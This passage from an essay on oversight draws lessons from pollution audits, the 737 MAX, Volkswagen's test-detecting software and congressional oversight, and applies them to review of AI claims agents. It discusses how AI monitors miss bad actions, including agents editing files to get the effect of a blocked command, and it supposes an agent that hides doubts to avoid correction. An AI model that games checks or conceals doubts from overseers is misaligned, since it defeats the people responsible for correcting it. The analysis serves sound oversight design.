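- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

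False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the auditors could measure pollution all along and that their incentives had stopped them from reporting it. The new system didn't end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the engineers found only 14%.

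Treated plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Part of this effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, which makes sense if plants were responding to the regulator's penalties, since these were harsh only for gross violations.

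Duflo and colleagues can't tell which of the four parts mattered most, because every treated plant received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, so the pay probably helped. The parts also support each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could take a bribe as well as the fixed fee, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers.

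There is also tentative evidence that rechecking some reports made others more accurate. Late in the experiment, engineers made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. Audit firms whose work had recently been checked this way reported more accurately at plants under that system, apparently because they realised that someone might check there too.

The insurer could recheck its reviewers the same way. If a second person repeated a random fifth of the reviews, the team's 72,000 minutes would cover 5,000 claims and 1,000 repeats. The margin around an estimated error rate of 1% would widen only from 0.25 to 0.28 percentage points. Management would learn how often two people disagree about the same file, but would still miss errors that both overlook.

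### The Boeing 737 MAX

Some inspectors in American aviation work for the manufacturers they inspect, much as the plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it authorises engineers at large manufacturers to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such people, supervised by an FAA office of fewer than 50.

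The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general published a timeline of the certification in 2020. The FAA at first delegated about a third of the project's certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. During 2016, Boeing also changed MCAS so that it could act at low speed and move the tail surface by as much as 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers didn't, and Boeing sent no certification documents that explained it.

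The FAA decided which parts of the design to examine itself, but it relied on Boeing to tell it what was new. According to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), Boeing staff discussed in 2013 how calling MCAS a new function might bring more scrutiny and pilot training. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

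In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House committee found that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and that none of them told the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure in their work. Like the auditors in Gujarat, these employees depended on the company they were checking.

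Throughout this period, the FAA had full formal authority to refuse to certify the aircraft or to take back any part of the work. But it failed the test of learning, so it had no reason to use that authority on MCAS.

In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after the estimate. In November 2019, the FAA took back the authority to approve individual 737 MAX aircraft for flight, which it had previously shared with Boeing.

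The FAA's own staff could never have checked every component. The agency had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, during which flying became much safer, so delegation didn't make these crashes inevitable. The arrangement failed where the company had both a reason to play down a change and control over what the FAA was told about it.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests that were public and honestly run. American regulators measured the exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and following a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could recognise these tests. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been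 running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

More laboratory tests wouldn't have helped, because these cars behaved differently whenever the usual signs of a test were present. By the rule of three, six thousand clean results would have put the upper limit on the violation rate at 0.05%, even though every one of these cars broke the rules on the road.

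The threat of heavy penalties didn't deter Volkswagen either, because its engineers had designed the software to bring the chance of detection close to zero. The company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in the United States.

People outside the testing system exposed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a research organisation called the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported emissions of 15 to 35 times the limit for one Volkswagen model and 5 to 20 times the limit for another. A third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that compliance on the road was possible.

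Regulators still needed more than a year to get an explanation. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and offered a recall, but California's regulator tested the recalled cars and found that the problem remained. That regulator and the EPA then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did. Independent data exposed the gap, but the regulators' power to keep new cars off the market probably did more to get Volkswagen to admit this.

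### What separates the successes from the failures

The seven cases differ on five conditions.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty the inspected party cares about | Very dirty plants in Gujarat; village heads facing re-election | Plants slightly above the limit |
| An inspector who doesn't depend on the inspected party | Gujarat's auditors after the reform | The same auditors before it; Boeing's authorised employees |
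| Data the inspected party doesn't control | Danish wages; road tests of Volkswagen's cars | Danish self-reported income; Boeing's account of MCAS |
| No way to tell when a check is happening | Surprise rechecks in Gujarat | Volkswagen's laboratory tests |
| An inspector who understands what is being inspected | Java's auditors, whose ratings partly matched those of independent engineers | FAA engineers who didn't know how MCAS had changed |

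No single condition was enough to make inspection work. The EPA was independent of Volkswagen and could impose enormous penalties, but for years its data came from tests that the cars could detect. Gujarat's auditors had the skill to measure pollution and could lose their licences for lying, but they still lied because they needed the plants' business.

Unpredictability matters less than the others when review is certain. Villages in Java stole less when they knew that auditors were coming, and they couldn't build a separate road for the auditors to inspect. Volkswagen also knew that its cars would be tested in a laboratory, but this didn't prevent cheating because its software could make the cars run differently during the test. Checks need to be unpredictable if most of the inspected party's conduct goes unchecked, or if that party can change its conduct for a check.

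Of the five conditions, independent data has the most consistent support. Its presence or absence distinguishes honest from dishonest reporting in both the Danish tax system and the Javanese village accounts, and its absence helps explain both corporate failures. But this judgment rests on comparing very different cases, because no experiment here varied the five conditions one at a time. The Gujarat reform changed several together. Neither the Danish comparison between two kinds of income nor the Javanese comparison between village heads was randomized.

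The evidence on failure is even thinner. The 737 MAX and Volkswagen cases are famous because they ended in disaster or scandal. Other manufacturers have checked their own work for regulators without such a result, and still others may be cheating undetected. Two selected cases can show how a regime fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

Most of the experiments also measured people and firms that inspectors visited or had promised to visit. The Danish letters and the surprise rechecks in Gujarat are the best evidence of an effect before or beyond a check, though the Gujarat evidence is tentative. Regulatory inspection therefore provides very little evidence that reviewing a 0.6% sample controls the other 99.4% of decisions.

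### Which conditions AI agents meet

None of these experiments involved AI agents, but each condition has a counterpart in the insurer's arrangement.

Penalties deter the company that runs the agents better than they deter the agents. The insurer also needs penalties less than a regulator does, because it can rewrite its agents' instructions once someone reports a fault.

A claims reviewer works for management, not for the agent, so the agent can't choose a more lenient reviewer or stop paying a strict one. But management loses money when agents overpay and saves it when they wrongly refuse, so a reviewer who reports many wrongful refusals may be as unwelcome as a strict auditor was in Gujarat. A state regulator that relied on the insurer's own reviews to judge how it treats customers would be accepting reports from people the insurer pays. Random assignment of outside reviewers, central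 payment and surprise rechecks would suit that situation well.

The insurer is even less independent of the model's developer. It can test the model's decisions on its own claims, but it relies mainly on the developer's account of what the model does elsewhere and how training changed it. The FAA was in a similar position with Boeing, except that it had the legal right to demand the documents.

Current practice is probably weakest on independent data. Reviewers often start from a file that the agents helped to write. In the Allianz system for spoiled food claims, one agent writes the summary that goes to the claims professional. Even if nobody intends to deceive, this summary is like self-reported income because it comes from the system being reviewed. The system also looks for a matching weather event. That evidence is closer to a Danish employer's wage report, because neither the customer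 nor the agent produces the weather record.

An insurer could also get invoices directly from repairers, confirm payments with banks and have separate software record each action an agent takes, so that reviewers don't depend on the agent's description. It can apply many of these checks to all million claims, as a tax authority does with wages. These checks would catch an agent that misread a receipt, but not one that applied the wrong policy clause to correct facts.

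People affected by an agent's actions are another independent source of evidence. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI did. As with the Volkswagen tests, the first useful evidence came from outside the organisation responsible for detecting the problem.

Reviews of AI agents are easier to make unpredictable than inspections of factories. An inspector has to travel to a plant, and the Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance, but the insurer's computer can choose which decisions to review after the agents have made them. Reviewing those real decisions is like testing Volkswagen's cars on the road, while testing the agents with invented claims is closer to testing the cars in a laboratory.

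Expertise is harder to judge. Experienced claims handlers are better than newcomers at recognizing a forged receipt. But even the advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to fix many of the silent defects, so knowing the subject may not be enough to anticipate mistakes that a human colleague would never make.

An inspector also has to know which version of a system they are reviewing. Boeing changed MCAS after the FAA had assessed it, and some of the engineers responsible for certification didn't find out. A developer can update an AI model in a day, and its written decisions may look the same afterward. If the files don't record which version decided each claim, reviewers can't tell whether the mistakes they find came from the current agents or from ones the developer has already replaced.

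## Escalation and who chooses what a person sees

Inspectors in Gujarat found more of the worst polluters when the regulator chose which plants to visit, and the US Supreme Court focuses on the decisions it has most reason to suspect. The insurer could also send its reviewers the claims most likely to be bad. But with escalation, whoever sets the threshold for flagging a claim largely decides what management learns about its agents.

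### What each kind of flag misses

Management sets the threshold itself when it uses a fixed rule, such as sending every claim above $10,000 to a person. It knows exactly which claims the rule won't send to a person, but so does anyone else who learns the limit. A customer could split a $15,000 repair into two invoices below it. Management also has to prevent the agents from changing the rule. Luo and Leon-Garcia describe applications whose agents may rearrange the application's components while it runs. Their design puts the human checkpoints in a written specification, which also limits what the agents may rearrange. Separate software enforces the specification, so the checkpoints don't depend on the agents' self-restraint.

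A classifier scores each claim, and somebody chooses the score above which a claim goes to a person. The size of the review team often determines this threshold. If reviewers have time for 4,000 claims, the insurer will set the threshold to flag about 4,000, however many bad decisions fall below it. A classifier trained on past fraud will also tend to miss mistakes that don't resemble fraud, including new ones made by the agents.

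An agent's threshold for flagging its own decisions comes mostly from its training, although management can add instructions. The agent may have information that nobody else has, such as which of two readings of a receipt it rejected. But it can report only the doubts it has, and an agent that confuses two dates probably doesn't doubt its reading. An agent that had learned to avoid correction might have doubts and not report them.

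Customers decide whether to complain, but the insurer influences that decision by making it easy or hard to do so. Customers may not know that a refusal was wrong, and they have little reason to report an overpayment.

The table applies the four kinds of flag to four invented bad decisions.

| Bad decision | Rule for claims over $10,000 | Fraud classifier | Agent | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
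| Pays $15,000 on a convincing forged invoice | Flags it | May flag it | Silent | Silent |
| Guesses at a blurred receipt and refuses $300 | Silent | Silent | May flag it | May complain |
| Confuses two dates and refuses $900 | Silent | Silent | Silent | May complain |
| Uses an outdated price list and pays $200 too much | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

If the agents made the last mistake a thousand times a month, the insurer would lose $200,000 and its reviewers would never receive a file about it.

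### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have studied the same choice in the US Congress, which delegates a great deal to government agencies and seems to pay little attention to what they do. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two forms of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines, on its own initiative, a sample of what agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) summarises the argument that a lack of direct monitoring doesn't show a lack of control, because others will raise the alarm and the prospect of that deters some misbehaviour.

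Alarms can even be the better form of control. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of unsigned student notes on the article, gives two reasons. Congress often states its goals so vaguely that a violation is hard to recognise until somebody complains. A complaint also identifies who suffered, which a patrol might not.

Both reasons apply to insurance. If a policy covers "reasonable" repair costs, a reviewer may see nothing wrong with a payment of $400 for a damaged roof, but a customer with three quotes of around $900 knows that is too little. Alarms also help catch the rare disasters that a random sample almost always misses. If the agents wrongly refused to pay for five emergency operations in a month, most of the five families would probably complain.

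The main difficulty is deciding which alarms to believe. Bawn points out that the people who raise them are by definition affected by the agency's decisions, so their reports aren't necessarily credible. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, compare three sources of information available to a legislator, each with a serious drawback:

- Monitoring an agency directly takes time and effort, and uses up much of what the legislator saved by delegating.
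- The agency usually has the information but may not want to reveal it.
- A third party saves the legislator the work but may mislead her to serve its own interests.

Lupia and McCubbins argue that delegation becomes abdication when legislators can't tell an agency's helpful actions from its harmful ones. This can happen even if legislators keep all their power to reward and punish, because they don't know when to use it. The insurer's management would be in this position if it failed the test of learning.

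In their model, a report can be credible because making it takes effort or money, because the sender would be penalized for lying, or because the sender is known to want the same thing as the legislator. An insurer could make complaints more credible by making them more laborious to file. The next table assumes that agents refuse 100,000 claims a month, 5,000 of them wrongly, and uses invented complaint rates.

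| | Complaining takes two minutes | Complaining takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused customers who complain | 2,000 (40%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Rightly refused customers who complain | 9,500 (10%) | 950 (1%) |
| Share of complaints that are justified | 17% | 51% |
| Wrongly refused customers who stay silent | 3,000 | 4,000 |

The quick procedure brings in 11,500 complaints, nearly twice as many as the ten reviewers could read. The slow one brings in 1,950, which would take about a third of their time, and half of those complaints are justified. But it also stops another 1,000 wronged customers from complaining, probably those with the least time or the poorest English. An insurer saves money when customers give up, so it shouldn't decide alone how hard it is to complain.

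Bawn adds that regulation usually affects two opposed groups, such as polluters and the people who breathe the pollution, and that legislators normally know what each group wants. Legislators can therefore expect complaints from both and allow for each group's bias. The insurer hears mostly from one side, so if management corrected its agents only in response to complaints, it would keep fixing wrongful refusals and leave overpayments alone, and the agents would gradually become too generous.

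### What rare intervention means

Oversight that relies on fire alarms is hard to judge from outside, because the overseer does very little until an alarm goes off. In the 1970s, Congress rarely held hearings on regulatory agencies, gave their budgets and appointments only a cursory look, and often knew little about their work. Many observers concluded that the agencies ran themselves.

Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), argued that the same evidence fits a theory of quiet congressional control. On this theory, committees use budgets to reward agencies that serve their constituents, influence appointments before the confirmation hearings, and have staff monitor agencies informally. They save public hearings for punishing agencies that get out of hand. The more effective the threat of these hearings is, the less often Congress has to hold them.

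Since the number of hearings couldn't settle the question, Weingast and Moran looked for different evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces many laws on competition and consumer protection, and chooses which of them to bring cases under. Weingast and Moran measured senators' support for consumer activism by their ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. These ratings alone predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1964 and 1976, when the Senate subcommittee overseeing the FTC had higher ratings, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer law on lending and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983), a longer article by Weingast and Moran, also tests the theory that agencies are independent against the theory that Congress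 controls them.

This resembles the comparison that separated Alder from Birch, because both test whether decisions change when the overseer's wishes do. In 1987 the political scientist Terry Moe argued that the theory shows how Congress could control agencies but gives no reason to expect that it does, according to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of unsigned notes on his article. Legislators answer an alarm only when votes depend on it, so agencies can act as they like within limits that nobody has measured.

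Moe also thought Congress's sanctions were weak. Cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too little is unlikely to make it enforce more. New laws are hard to pass, and the president, not Congress, appoints the commissioners. Moe credited President Nixon with appointing two successive FTC chairmen who cleared out staff hired through political connections and turned the agency into an active defender of consumers. Congress mostly went along with these changes.

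This last objection is the most damaging to the statistical evidence. If Nixon changed the FTC, or if public enthusiasm for consumer protection influenced both senators and officials, the agency's cases would follow the subcommittee's ratings even if the subcommittee had no influence on the agency.

Later events don't support the theory of quiet control either. After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before, and its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. This change could have been a good test of the theory, but the estimates stop in 1976. The FTC continued its activist programme until 1979, when senators criticised it in public hearings. Over the next two years Congress halted its most controversial investigations and restricted its powers. Weingast and Moran blame the delay on the many cases already under way, and perhaps on a stubborn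 or short-sighted chairman. Whatever the cause, Congress had to intervene openly to make the agency change course.

Hall and Miler (2008) similarly observe that procedures reduce the need for legislators to intervene but don't remove it, and that procedures sometimes need an intervention to work. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* concludes that congressional oversight has a significant effect on agencies. That supports the idea that oversight works when Congress uses it, but it is weaker evidence about the years when Congress doesn't.

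An insurer has better ways than Congress to find out what its own inaction means.

| Observation | If management has quiet control | If it has none |
|---|---|---|
| Management rarely intervenes | Expected | Also expected |
| Reviewers check random claims that nobody flagged | They find few bad decisions | They may find few or many |
| Management changes a standard for a random half of claims | Decisions change in that half only | Decisions change in neither half |
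| Management plants a fault that should raise a flag | Somebody receives the flag and acts | The fault continues |

The third test avoids Moe's objection. Management could tell the agents to accept bank statements in place of blurred receipts, but only for a randomly chosen half of claims. Anything else that affected the agents' decisions that week would affect both halves, so a difference between them would almost certainly come from the instruction. The insurer could then reopen the refusals in the other half, so that no customer lost money because of the experiment.

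### Dividing reviews between flagged and unflagged claims

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) argues that investigations of officials' decisions are not assigned at random and shouldn't be, because they should go to cases where a mistake is likely. This is clearly right when the goal is to find mistakes.

Reviewers who read only flagged claims don't learn how many bad decisions went unflagged, so they can't calculate the flags' miss rate. The table compares two insurers that each send 4,000 flagged claims to reviewers.

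| | Insurer with good flags | Insurer with poor flags |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions among the 4,000 flagged claims | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Bad decisions among the 996,000 others | 300 | 8,800 |
| Miss rate of the flags | 20% | 88% |
| Bad decisions expected in 2,000 random reviews of the others | 0.6 | 18 |

The two insurers look identical from their flagged claims alone, and reading those files more carefully or hiring more people to read them wouldn't help. The random reviews reveal the difference within a month. If reviewers at the second insurer found 18 bad decisions in their 2,000 random files, they could estimate that between about 5,300 and 14,100 remained among the unflagged claims. The flags would then be missing between about 82% and 92% of all bad decisions.

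A clean result is less reassuring than it sounds. If the 2,000 random reviews turned up nothing, the formula for a clean sample gives

(1 − 0.05^(1/2,000)) × 996,000 ≈ 1,490

so about 1,490 unflagged decisions could still be bad. Since the flags found 1,200, they could still be missing 55% of all bad decisions, even if the reviewers made no mistakes. Several clean months in a row would lower that limit if neither the agents nor the flags changed.

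The next table shows what the insurer gains and gives up by dividing its reviews differently. It assumes that 3 in 10 flagged claims are bad however many the classifier flags. The share would probably be higher with fewer flags, because the classifier would flag only the claims with the highest scores.

| Flagged claims reviewed | Random reviews of the rest | Bad decisions among the flagged claims | Upper limit on other bad decisions after a clean random check |
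|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 1,800 | No limit |
| 5,500 | 500 | 1,650 | 5,940 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,490 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 600 | 750 |
| 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 499 |

With a move from the first row to the third, reviewers miss 600 bad decisions a month that they could have found. That is a serious drawback, and the affected customers would have good reason to object. An insurer that already has a good estimate of its flags' miss rate could reasonably move towards the second row, and return to the third whenever the developer changes the model. An insurer with new agents and an untested classifier has more to learn from random reviews.

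Management should fix the number of random reviews in advance. When flags pile up, a busy manager will be tempted to cancel the random reviews, because each flagged file may involve an angry customer, while a random file usually turns out to be fine. But the months with the most flags may be when the agents have changed and management most needs the random reviews. Any flagged claims that reviewers have no time to read should go back into the pool for random selection, since otherwise nobody will examine them.

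Reviewers could also work from a single queue without knowing which files were flagged. With 4,000 flagged and 2,000 random files, about 1 in 5 would contain a bad decision, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 among the random files alone. Reviewers might then miss a smaller share of the bad decisions, as people did in the visual search experiments when targets were common. The benefit may be smaller for the random files, because their bad decisions are of kinds that aren't flagged, and those kinds would still be rare in the queue.

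### Programmers who approve less and interrupt more

The dispute over rare intervention also arises, on a smaller scale, in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. Experienced users of Claude Code approve everything automatically more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. The typical turn takes about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 1 in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic collected these data before it made escalation the default on most plans in August 2026.

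The agent also decides when to involve its user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% to get approval before acting. Anthropic takes the increase on complex tasks as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The study doesn't count the times the agent should have stopped but didn't, so it can't give a miss rate.

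For agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who allow their agents more freedom. Both explanations are plausible, but either way, people were less often involved where a mistake was probably harder to spot. The figure across all tasks was 73%. That is an upper limit, because Anthropic had Claude classify the calls, and manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

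Claude also judged that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is reassuring for programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their code. For the insurer, 0.8% of a million monthly decisions would be 8,000, more than its reviewers could read even if they did nothing else. The comparison is rough because a tool call is a smaller unit than a settled claim.

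Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest alternative, that experienced users stop paying attention, because inattentive users would presumably interrupt less. A user who stops an agent and redirects it has real authority over what it does next.

It is harder to tell from the interruptions how much authority users have over the other 91% of turns. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions by users of all experience levels, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions came from users who already had enough help or who wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Users who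 reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, intervened less often over time. Between August and December 2025, their average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as a good sign too, and it may be, since a better agent needs less correction. But if more intervention can also be a good sign, because it can indicate watchful users, counting interventions can't establish how much control people have. Moe's question about Congress applies here as well, namely how far the agent could stray before anyone stopped it.

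In *Looks Fine to Me*, the best available evidence on that, participants missed most silent defects regardless of their experience with AI agents, though the study included only 36 people. Experienced users may therefore be better at noticing when an agent is stuck or has misunderstood them than at noticing convincing but faulty work.

Anthropic advises against rules that require people to approve every action, and recommends that regulators focus on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. Its data support the first half of that advice better than the second, because they don't measure how well people monitor agents. A developer could measure this by planting known faults in a few agent sessions, with the users' consent, and counting how many of the faults users stop before the work is finished.

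## Using AI systems to review AI decisions

Since people overlook so many faults in an agent's work, the obvious answer is to have another AI system check every decision and have people supervise that system. At the insurer, a reviewing system would read all one million claims, and the ten reviewers would check its verdicts.

Using AI systems to review AI decisions would be cheap. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models on code review. The largest cost about 9 cents a review and the smallest about half a cent. At those prices, a million reviews a month would cost about $86,000 with the largest model or $4,600 with the smallest, compared with $8 million for human reviewers. Reading a claim differs from reading code, but AI review would still be cheaper even if these estimates were far too low.

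### Cursor's automatic reviewer

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the system the company built to check the agent's actions before they run. Many actions skip this check because a fixed list allows them or because they run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can do little damage. For the rest, a small AI model judges the action by what the user asked for and how much harm a mistake would do. The model can read files first, since whether a command to run a script is safe depends on the script.

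The system blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. It then sends the agent an explanation, and the agent often finds a safer way to continue. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Some of Cursor's corporate customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

These figures measure how rarely the system blocks actions, not how often its decisions are right. A system that blocked actions at random could also block 4%. Cursor's developers tested their system on 6,122 labelled actions from staff sessions and on invented dangerous cases, but they don't report a miss rate.

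### Miss rates from 10% to 81%

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the reviewing system for OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. The test used invented cases in which the agent went further than its user wanted. Anthropic tested Claude Code's classifier on 52 real cases of that kind.

Researchers outside the company made the task harder. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 tasks that were deliberately vague about limits, such as which files an instruction covered. Shen and colleagues used 55 faulty code changes by AI agents, all of which had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests.

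| Test | Bad actions or changes the system passed |
|---|---|
| Codex, invented cases (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% |
| Claude Code, 52 real cases (Anthropic) | 17% |
| Claude Code, vague limits (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |
| Three Claude models, faulty code (Shen and colleagues) | 45% to 78%, depending on model and effort |

The rates don't contradict each other because the cases differ so much, as Ji and colleagues say of their own result. In their test, the classifier never examined 37% of the actions because it skips edits to files inside a project, and agents sometimes edited a file to get the same effect as a dangerous command. But it also passed 70% of the bad actions it did examine. Shen and colleagues' labels are open to dispute because, for 32 of the 55 faulty changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

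The insurer should probably expect a rate closer to the higher ones, because a wrongly refused claim looks much like a rightly refused one and is harder to spot than a dangerous action like deleting a database.

People can do far worse than these systems, though. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped only about 5%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about. They were answering prompts in the middle of other work, so the result is much stronger evidence against a 4.3-second review of every claim than against a twelve-minute review. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live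 systems themselves.

### When both systems make the same mistake

Suppose 1% of the insurer's decisions are bad and the reviewing system catches 90% of bad decisions. If its mistakes are independent of the agents', the share of all claims that are bad and slip through is

1% × 10% = 0.1%

or 1,000 claims a month. Now suppose half the bad decisions are of a kind that the reviewing system always misjudges, perhaps because it confuses the same two dates as the agents. It still catches 90% of the others, so the share becomes

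0.5% + 0.5% × 10% = 0.55%

or 5,500 claims. The system's true catch rate is then 45%. Management may go on believing the 90% if that figure came from invented test cases that left this kind out.

Extra reviewing systems do little about a blind spot they all share. In the table, a claim stands only if every system approves it.

| Reviewing systems | Bad decisions left if mistakes are independent | Bad decisions left if all systems misjudge half |
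|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| 2 | 100 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 10 | 5,005 |

Nobody has measured this overlap for insurance claims, but AI models share many mistakes on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Some of these mistakes may be defensible, because people also disagreed about many of the items.

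Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their mistakes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

Using a reviewing system from a different model family helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges in the same family and 0.34 between judges in different families. By Kohli's formula, a pair from one family counts as 1.3 independent votes and a pair from two families as 1.5. Using better models may not make their mistakes more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models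 and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

Many programmers use the same AI product to write and review code, which is the arrangement most exposed to shared mistakes. In the peer-reviewed study *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that AI agents had written and AI systems had reviewed. The same product did both in 84% of them. One product can run several models, and people may have reviewed the code as well, so the figure doesn't show how often a model's code was reviewed only by that same model.

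### Sampling approvals and rejections

People can look for shared mistakes by reading a random sample of the claims the system approved, much as they would check unflagged claims. They also need to read a sample of its rejections to learn how many good decisions it stops. Suppose the system rejects 1% of good decisions, and the ten reviewers read 3,000 approvals and 3,000 rejections without making mistakes.

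| | Independent mistakes | Half the bad decisions always misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the system rejects | 18,900 | 14,400 |
| Bad decisions expected in 3,000 rejections | 1,430 | 940 |
| Bad decisions expected in 3,000 approvals | 3 | 17 |
| Miss rate management could infer (95% interval) | 2% to 24% | 42% to 67% |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that human labels can be used to correct the results of even a biased AI judge, provided that people label a random sample and label it well. In the paper's simulated example, a judge's scores agreed closely with a person's, but its preference for long answers hid a real improvement in a set of shorter ones. An insurer's reviewing system could likewise agree with people on most claims and still be consistently unfair to customers who write briefly.

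A miss rate measured on one set of agents may also be wrong for the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one correction to several models without a good reason, so the insurer should draw a new sample after an update to either system.

Even a random sample can't reveal mistakes that people share with the reviewing system. Anthropic's study with paid testers gives a hint of this. The classifier passed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. Perhaps some commands looked harmless to both. The insurer's reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes in claims the system approved than their usual miss rate suggests, especially if they can see its verdict.

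A sample of approvals also leaves out decisions that never reach the reviewing system, like the file edits in Ji and colleagues' test. Management has to draw some claims from the agents' full record to find such decisions.

Reading all 18,900 rejections would take 32 reviewers. With only ten, the insurer would have to send most rejections back to the agents, as Cursor does, so two AI systems would settle them with no person involved.

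### False confidence and the reply to it

Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion. A firm that replaces human checks with AI checks can count many more decisions as verified, so the measurability gap seems to close. But if the AI checker fails in the same ways as the agent it reviews, more errors get through while the firm's figures look stable.

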